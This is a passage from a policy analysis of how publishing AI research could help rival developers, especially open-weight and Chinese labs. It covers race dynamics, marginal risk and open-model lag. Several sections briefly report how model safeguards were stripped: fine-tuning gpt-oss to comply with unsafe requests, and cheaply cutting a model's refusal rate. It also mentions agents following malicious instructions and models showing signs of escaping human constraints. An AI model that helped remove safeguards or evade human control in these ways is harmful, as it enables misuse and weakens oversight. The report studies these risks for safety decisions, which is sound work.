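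OpenAI had other possible motives for slowing down. It was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It was also preparing to go public, and the US government was working out how to review models before release. Under the caution rating method, a costly delay that probably had other motives would lower the top of OpenAI's range by 10 points instead of 20.

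OpenAI became visibly more careful between July and September, though there was no sign that its rivals had fallen behind. So a company can hold back for a few weeks after a bad incident or test result even when a rival is close. OpenAI might still have waited longer with a bigger lead, but nothing it has published shows whether it would have.

### Calls to slow down together

Company leaders often say competition keeps them from slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down by itself. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*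 (2026).

Their employers became more explicit in the autumn. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). At a staff meeting, Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the promise he made to the United Nations on September 23. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but did not want pacing to mean an end to innovation.

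By November, the proposals were more specific. Amodei outlined a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested a starting point for shared safety standards.

A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a joint slowdown that nobody has agreed to. The Future of Life Institute examined earlier calls for such a slowdown and found that all of them depended on many companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first. Critics also argue that a slowdown would protect the companies already in the lead.

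These calls still provide some evidence about the effect of a narrow lead. Employees have less reason than their companies to invent an excuse for racing, and over a thousand of them described the same pressure. But they described the pressure of having any competitors at all, which might be just as strong with a three-month lead as with a two-month lead. In that case, a small spillover would not change it.

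### An experiment with 338 participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

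The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. In the 90% group, a player who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds would face a 30% risk.

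The rules make it possible to compare some simple strategies. The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player who is unsafe for a single round against a safe rival wins the whole prize at little risk, even in the 90% group. But in the 60% and 90% groups, two players who are always unsafe do far worse than two safe players.

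Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected that players would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later.

They then looked for other patterns, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. In the most detailed analysis, a rival's unsafe choice would raise a player's chance of choosing unsafe development next from, say, 50% to about 65%, if the player was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development. This pattern held in every analysis that included the rival's last move.

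The effect of position was less certain. After both players had chosen safe development, being one step behind instead of level raised the same 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again.

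These results support the idea that competition can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid, but they can't show how much a company's caution falls when its lead shrinks. Every participant faced one rival under the same rules, so the experiment never compared strong and weak competition. Players' positions also depended on their own earlier choices, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Participants risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can harm millions of other people. Companies also have investors, regulators and safety staff who may want different things, and they compete for much longer than the experiment's nine rounds.

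The reaction to a rival's conduct is probably the most useful finding for a team deciding whether to publish. If companies react in the same way, a careless developer close behind the leader does more damage than a careful one at the same distance, because its conduct may persuade the leader to cut corners too. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this reaction, since its leader responds only to how capable and hostile the follower is. Anthropic's policy does depend on rivals' conduct, since the company promises to match rivals' precautions only if all the relevant rivals are careful. The recipient's caution could therefore matter both for what the recipient does and for how the leader responds.

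### Closest peers and distant followers

Anthropic's policy counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or will soon have one. It doesn't define "soon" or a "significant lead". Suppose Anthropic privately treats three months as significant. If its nearest rival is 3.2 months behind, a paper that helps that rival catch up by half a month releases Anthropic from its promise to delay. If another company is already one month behind, the promise doesn't apply with or without the paper.

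How long a leader wants to pause also affects which rivals matter. Suppose a leader has one rival a month behind and a follower four months behind, about as far back as the best open-weight models. The leader stops completely, and any company that doesn't join the pause keeps advancing at the leader's previous pace. The table shows how long the leader can wait before one of them catches up.

| Who pauses | No spillover | Half a month of uplift to the close rival | Half a month of uplift to the follower |
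|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 1 month | 0.5 months | 1 month |
| The leader and the close rival | 4 months | 4 months | 3.5 months |

When the leader pauses alone, only uplift to its closest rival shortens the time it can wait. Once the leader and that rival have agreed to pause together, uplift to the follower shortens that time. In Gan's model, the follower would need more than four months to catch up, but the comparison would stay the same.

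OpenAI's pauses in the summer lasted only a few weeks, far too short for a follower four months behind to catch up, so distant followers are unlikely to have influenced them much. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also end before such a follower caught up, but with only one or two months to spare. A year-long pause would be much harder to sustain unless the follower paused too.

Concerns about followers are already part of the debate over a national slowdown in AI development. Axios reported in July that American companies and policymakers feared losing the lead in AI to China, where open-weight models were closing the gap. If all the leading American companies agreed to slow down, their nearest competitors outside the agreement would be Chinese developers, so this fear makes more sense for a national pause than for a pause by one company.

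Unless the leaders have agreed to slow down together, a team should count only the direct effect of uplift to a follower several months behind, and put the effect on the lead at or near zero. If the leaders do agree, the team should measure the lead from them to the most advanced developer outside the agreement. Half a month of uplift to that developer would then use up half a month of the time the agreement was meant to provide.

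## Gains to developers who release their model weights

For a follower several months behind, the direct effect of uplift matters most. If the follower releases its model weights, that effect includes what everyone who downloads the models does with them.

### What the developer can no longer do

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for abuse, ban customers, fix the model for all users at once or withdraw it. A company that publishes the weights permanently loses most of that control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosting sites can delete copies, which hinders casual misusers, but people who saved a copy can keep using and sharing it. Fixes reach only the users who choose to install them.

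Users can also remove safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the copy then refused almost nothing and was still about as capable as before. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), an attacker doesn't have to collect harmful examples for such training, because the safety-trained model will write them if prompted. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which releases open-weight models.

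Some open models have few safeguards to remove. When the non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Other testers found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can still fix those weaknesses.

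Precautions taken before training last longer. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. But removing only some of it may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found the model no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Users can also give a filtered model the missing information through a search tool.

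### Whose caution counts

Tse and colleagues divide potential users of an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. A release reaches all of them at once. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards, because a professional team can remove them and publish the modified model.

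For misuse, then, the caution that matters is that of the least careful user capable of serious harm. The developer's own caution still affects what it leaves out of the training data, and whether and when it releases the model. The developer's caution also affects the risks it runs before release, such as losing control of a model during testing.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised an early version of this concern in a 2016 email to the other founders. He wrote that if there were a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" (quoted in Willison 2024). Sutskever thought OpenAI should share less of its science as advanced AI drew nearer, although openness would help it recruit in the meantime. Elon Musk replied "Yup",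 according to the extract that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with him.

Sutskever's unscrupulous reader needs enormous computing power, because anyone working from published science must still train the AI. Someone who downloads finished weights needs much less. The largest open models are still expensive to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced groups to misuse them. That protection is temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

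### The marginal-risk test

An open model may let people do harm that they could already do with a search engine, a closed model or an older open one. Its marginal risk is only the harm it adds. The main statement of this test comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who set out six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
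2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish what already defends against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The marginal risk of releasing model weights depends heavily on the threat. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They judged it higher for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models made these much easier to produce, ran on ordinary devices and had already caused documented harm.

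Of seven earlier studies of misuse, six skipped or only partly completed some of the test's steps, so they couldn't show by themselves that open models added risk. The test doesn't weigh a release's benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The *gpt-oss* study is the best evidence from 2025 that the marginal risk is small. Besides removing the model's refusals, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own methods to train it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's four main tests and did worse on the other three. Overall, it was only slightly ahead of existing open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's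 safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of OpenAI's "High" danger threshold.

The comparisons could mislead in either direction. The researchers didn't give rival open models the same dangerous training, which makes gpt-oss seem to add more than it did. But they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had its refusals removed, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version. If real safeguards stop many attackers, gpt-oss added more than this comparison suggests. The finding is also weak evidence of what an open model far ahead of all earlier ones would add.

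More capable open models have since weakened the argument that releasing weights adds little to the risk of hacking. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a simulated company network. The model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights.

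The best closed models did much better, reaching step 28.5 on average against Kimi K3's 17. But the evaluators had switched off safeguards that the public versions of those closed models have. A criminal would therefore have to choose between a weaker model with no working safeguards and a stronger one that may refuse or report the request. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

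Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement on judging openness by marginal risk, but a year later Bengio and colleagues warned that small increases can add up to a large one. If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, every release looks acceptable, but the total risk rises by 63%. A team can guard against this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, or by setting a limit on total risk.

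*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the added risk of open models as unclear. For a team deciding whether to publish a paper, the evidence supports a low estimate of that risk if the recipient's model would resemble open models already available, and a much higher estimate if it would be the best open model.

### How much time the lag gives defenders

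The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have until open models catch up to prepare for attackers who face no safeguards. AISI estimated a shorter lag than the eight months reported for general ability in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

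| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, open models released from January to September | 6–10 months |
| Digital Watch, on tests from April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
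| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag is generous to open models. It counts an open model as having caught up once its score is statistically hard to distinguish from a closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones.

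What the lag means for the weight depends on how long defenders need:

months of exposure = time defenders need − lag (or zero, if the lag is longer)

Suppose defenders need six months to find and repair the flaws that a new closed model can exploit. If open models are ten months behind, defenders finish with four months to spare, and half a month of uplift to the best open-weight developer does no harm of this kind. If the lag is four months, defenders are already exposed for two months, and the uplift extends that to two and a half. The latest estimate of the lag in hacking is six to seven months, which leaves little or no time to spare, so a team shouldn't assume the uplift is harmless.

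Some defences take much longer to put in place than any of these lags. If a country needed three years to prepare for AI-assisted biological attacks, half a month of uplift would add half a month of exposure whether the lag was four months or ten.

Some attacks also depend on the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks during that delay, at roughly $1,000 each. A six-month head start doesn't solve this problem, because new fixes appear all the time. Browser makers have to shorten the delay.

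Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Research that helps an open-weight developer improve its models gives both attackers and defenders a better tool, but the attackers may be quicker to use it.

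A developer can lengthen the lag by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The delay is a sign of caution, but two weeks is short for organisations that take months to update their systems.

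### The same method at a closed and an open-weight follower

Suppose the safety team's cheap training method reaches two followers, one closed and one open-weight. Each is four months behind the frontier and gains 0.6 months from the method.

| | Closed follower | Open-weight follower |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Its own customers | Anyone who downloads the model or a modified copy |
| Reversibility | Can repair or withdraw the model | Can't recall copies or force users to update |
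| Monitoring | Can see requests and ban customers | Sees only the use it hosts itself |
| Time to respond | Can act after the first signs of abuse | Must act before release; afterwards, others have to defend themselves |

We can use the earlier caution example to turn these differences into weights. An unprotected model four months behind the frontier would do 50 units of harm. We assume that 30 of these come from misuse and 20 from accidents and loss of control, and that each of the two followers' precautions let 40% of the harm through while that follower controls the model. We also assume that people can already do 6 units of the misuse harm by getting around the leaders' safeguards.

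| | Closed follower | Open-weight follower |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and loss of control | 8 | 8 |
| Misuse that safeguards don't stop | 12 | 30 |
| Misuse already possible with leaders' models | −6 | −6 |
| Added harm | 14 | 32 |
| Weight (harm from one more month) | 2.6 | 6.1 |

The weights are again calculated by assuming that potential harm doubles every four months. With 0.6 months of uplift, the method causes about 1.6 units of harm through the closed follower and 3.6 through the open-weight one, though both are equally careful. The first row is the same for both because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. The open-weight follower's value in that row may be too low, since users can weaken a model's safeguards even by retraining it for harmless purposes.

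If a better open model is already available, misusers will use that one instead. Neither follower then adds any misuse, and both weights fall to 1.5. A team should therefore reserve the high weight for developers whose next model would lead the open-weight field in at least one dangerous ability.

Measuring a gain in months of general progress can understate the gain in hacking ability. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* attributes all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, which more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had also trained it on hacking tasks, so a general-purpose method might not have the same effect.

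An open release also passes uplift to other developers. In the earlier estimate, a small group that only adapts other people's models gained nothing from the cheap training method. But if the open-weight follower releases a better model 0.6 months sooner, the group can start adapting it up to 0.6 months sooner. The team has to count such gains separately, along with benefits to safety researchers, to companies that build on open models (including American users of Chinese ones), and to competition.

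A developer that has released model weights before may not release its next model's. Meta and Alibaba have both released open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through online access. If the team thinks there is a 75% chance that a follower will publish its next model's weights, the follower's expected weight in this example is 5.2. A closed follower may also publish its model weights later, or someone may steal them, so its weight should be somewhat higher than 2.6 if its security is poor.

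## Gains to Chinese developers, and what flows back

Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American team worried about open-weight followers is often worried about China too. Some people see this as a further reason not to publish, arguing that American companies pay for the research and Chinese companies then read the papers and build the same thing for less.

### The fast-follower argument

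In a well-known comment from November 2024, reprinted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the essayist Gwern summarised what the physicist Steve Hsu had said after a trip to China. On this account, China had no crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It would let the Americans race ahead, then "stroll along, and scoop up the results" and beat them on cost. Gwern adds in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that rival countries could "borrow/steal/imitate" the first AGI once they knew it was possible.

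Gwern argues against racing and doesn't mention published papers or Chinese carelessness. Gwern asks what the winner would do with its lead if rivals can catch up within a year or two. This supports a case against publishing only if one assumes that Chinese companies mainly copy, that they copy from papers, and that Americans do most of the publishing.

Hsu says that the Chinese government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier of AI, in clarifications quoted under *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024). But they may want something other than AGI from it. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

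The argument is also awkward for people who fear that China would overtake an American leader that paused. The blog post *America First* points out that if Chinese companies depend on American models for their progress, they may be unable to take the lead when American progress slows. A follower that copies more gains more from a published paper but is less able to make progress alone.

### Papers and the other channels

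Mahmood (2026), in testimony for the America First Policy Institute, calls China a "fast-following adversary" but puts much of the blame on theft. American officials are especially concerned about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since late 2024, often through proxies, and distillation was the core of their strategy.

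Anthropic attributes the narrow gap between Chinese and US models to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, whose targets included its own models. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think distillation is only part of the explanation. Epoch AI says knowledge can also spread through gossip and researchers changing jobs.

| Channel | From the US to China | From China to the US | Does withholding a paper close it? |
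|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Moonshot took up an American optimiser | Nvidia took up DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Model outputs | Chinese companies distilled American models | Nvidia trained models on answers from DeepSeek's R1 | No |
| Downloaded weights | DeepSeek built two smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama | Anysphere built a coding model on one of Moonshot's | No |
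| Staff and gossip | Researchers return from American companies | Chinese graduates join American companies | Hardly |

These other channels, like independent discovery, limit how much a developer gains from a paper, so a team achieves less by keeping the paper private.

### Methods that crossed in both directions

One method that went to China and came back is a form of reinforcement learning. In 2017, OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the score each answer will get, and reinforces answers that score higher than predicted. The critic is often as large as the main model, so it uses a lot of memory and computing power.

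DeepSeek removed the critic. Its paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and training compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the right ones.

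DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. In February the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, switched from PPO to GRPO for its Tülu 3.1 model, and Nvidia used GRPO in its Llama-Nemotron models that spring. The method had been public for a year, so R1's proof that it mattered apparently did more to persuade American developers to use it than the published description had.

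Muon, an optimiser, made a similar round trip. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon in the United States in late 2024. The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon evens out the change across a whole matrix of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate. The early tests used small models.

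In February 2025, Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* described two changes that made Muon work on larger models. One shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and the other matches the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's. Moonshot found that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. By that autumn, PyTorch, the software library that Meta created and much of the field uses, included Muon, with Moonshot's size adjustment as an option.

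By the earlier formula, halving all training compute would be worth about 3.1 months to a developer whose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, but Muon is probably worth far less. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), researchers at Stanford tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the speed-up from optimisers of this type fell to about 1.1 times on their largest models. That speed-up would be worth about 0.4 months.

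Attention methods have also spread in both directions. Alibaba adopted Google's grouped-query attention, and Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's compact alternative. Anysphere built its coding model on one of Moonshot's, so American programmers may well be using DeepSeek's design without knowing it.

These examples show that research flows in both directions, but not which flow is larger. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, most Chinese laboratories publish their models' source code and weights. The leading American companies reveal little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't see what they borrow. The American companies are ahead and probably have less to learn. But Chinese companies have fewer chips and a strong reason to study efficiency, so their papers on that subject are the most likely to contain something new to the leaders.

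### American companies that run Chinese models

Finished models also flow back. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that the companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

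The investigators examined three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified it.
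- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how much American companies use such models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites broader figures from the investigation. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for years.

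The chairmen fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress created a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. But a company can't replace a Chinese model if it doesn't know that its supplier's product contains one.

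The investigation also describes direct harm. Testers spent about $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

A team that counts the benefit to American users of Chinese models should also count their dependence on those models as a harm.

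### Why estimates of the gap disagree

Recent estimates put Chinese models anywhere from nearly level with American ones to most of a year behind. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reports a smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects export controls and a crackdown on distillation to hold Chinese companies back.

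| Source | Date | What it describes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Performance of Chinese and American models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| House committees | September 2026 | Building complete cyberattack tools | About 5 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Performance of the top models | About 3% |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | How far Chinese models may fall behind | Up to 9 months |

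The gap between Chinese and American models can shrink in percentage terms while growing in months. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on a test and American scores are rising by two points a month. A Chinese model that scores 6% lower is 4.8 points behind, or 2.4 months. Later, the best American score is 90 and rising by only half a point a month, because few hard questions remain. A Chinese model that scores 3% lower is then 2.7 points behind, or 5.4 months.

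The choice of test also matters. Bloomberg Intelligence noted that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding, where a model writes software with little supervision. Gradient Flow's undated analysis, *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, finds a large American lead in coding agents that doesn't appear to be closing. Both can be true, because a model can rank high on one benchmark and still perform worse as a product.

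The committees reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their evidence is that Z.ai's model matched the attack-building ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier, so the gap is only a month shorter than assumed. The more important change is that anyone can download Z.ai's model, whereas Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

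So a team should choose the estimate that fits the harm. To estimate the effect on the lead, it needs the lag in general ability or, better, in the ability to do AI research. To assess misuse, it needs to know what the models can do. CNAS (2026), a report from an American security think tank, likewise recommends judging Chinese systems by their absolute abilities as well as their distance behind American ones.

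### Nationality as a stand-in for caution

The Future of Life Institute's scores allow a rough test of treating American companies as careful and Chinese ones as careless, a shortcut that a team might take if it has no time to rate each developer. Of the 15 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese company, the American company has the higher overall score in 13. But in current harms, the domain closest to outcomes, the American company does better in only nine pairs, the Chinese company does better in five, and one pair is tied.

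Nationality therefore predicts a developer's caution better than chance, but it fails in the cases where a team most needs help, such as Meta and xAI. It also hides differences between Chinese developers. CNAS reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. This is a reason to give DeepSeek a higher weight, but it is weak evidence about Z.ai, which held back GLM-5.3's model weights for two weeks of safety evaluation.

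Chinese law requires some precautions regardless of a company's attitude. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable and the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

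Those rules give limited protection against the harms counted here. Many of the questions concern politics and social order, so a model can pass and still help a hacker. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, not to copies that people download abroad. Broader rules may be coming. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

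Chinese officials are also hearing stronger warnings. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

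The essay is good evidence that the party now takes these dangers seriously enough to discuss them in its own journal, but it reveals little about how any company trains or tests a model. By the standard applied to American companies' calls for a slowdown, it should barely change a developer's rating. Binding rules on training and release would justify lower weights for every Chinese developer they covered.

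### A careless company or a rival state

Many people who want to keep research from Chinese developers would object even if those developers were very careful, because they fear what the Chinese government could do with advanced AI. Some evidence supports that concern. According to IANS, the House investigators found a July 2026 tender for a military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's models, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

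| | Worry about carelessness | Worry about a rival state's power |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of harm | Accidents and misuse | Deliberate use by the government |
| Useful evidence | Safety tests, incidents, release decisions | Military purchases, government access, chips |
| Effect of better precautions | Less harm | Little change, or more harm if weapons become more reliable |
| Does it apply to a careless American company? | Yes | No, for a team that fears only Chinese power |

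Mixing worries about carelessness with worries about Chinese state power produces the wrong weights. In the earlier example, a month of uplift to an open-weight follower had a weight of 6.1. An American and a Chinese developer with the same capability and precautions should both get that figure. A team that also fears Chinese state power can add a separate amount to the Chinese developer's weight, say 2, for a total of 8.1. If better precautions then halve the harm from carelessness, the Chinese developer's weight falls to about 5. A team that had attributed the full 8.1 to carelessness would halve all of it and get about 4.

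The distinction is especially important for safety research. An army would rather have a model that follows orders and doesn't invent facts, so the safety team's truthfulness method could make a Chinese model both less likely to cause an accident and more useful to the military. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that governments should publish methods for keeping AI under control because these "only help against loss of control" and give no advantage over other countries, but this is too optimistic.

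How much extra to add depends on whose power the team fears. A team in India might add some for both the United States and China. Noahpinion, an economics blog, warns that a large, sustained lead by either country could upset the balance between them, because the country with the better AI could hack the other with little risk of retaliation in kind. On that view, some help to the country that is behind could reduce the danger.

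An agreement between the two governments could reduce both worries, but there is little to take into account yet. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that in writing after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). A team has no reason to lower its estimate for state power because of the talks until there are terms that each side can check.

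### If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing

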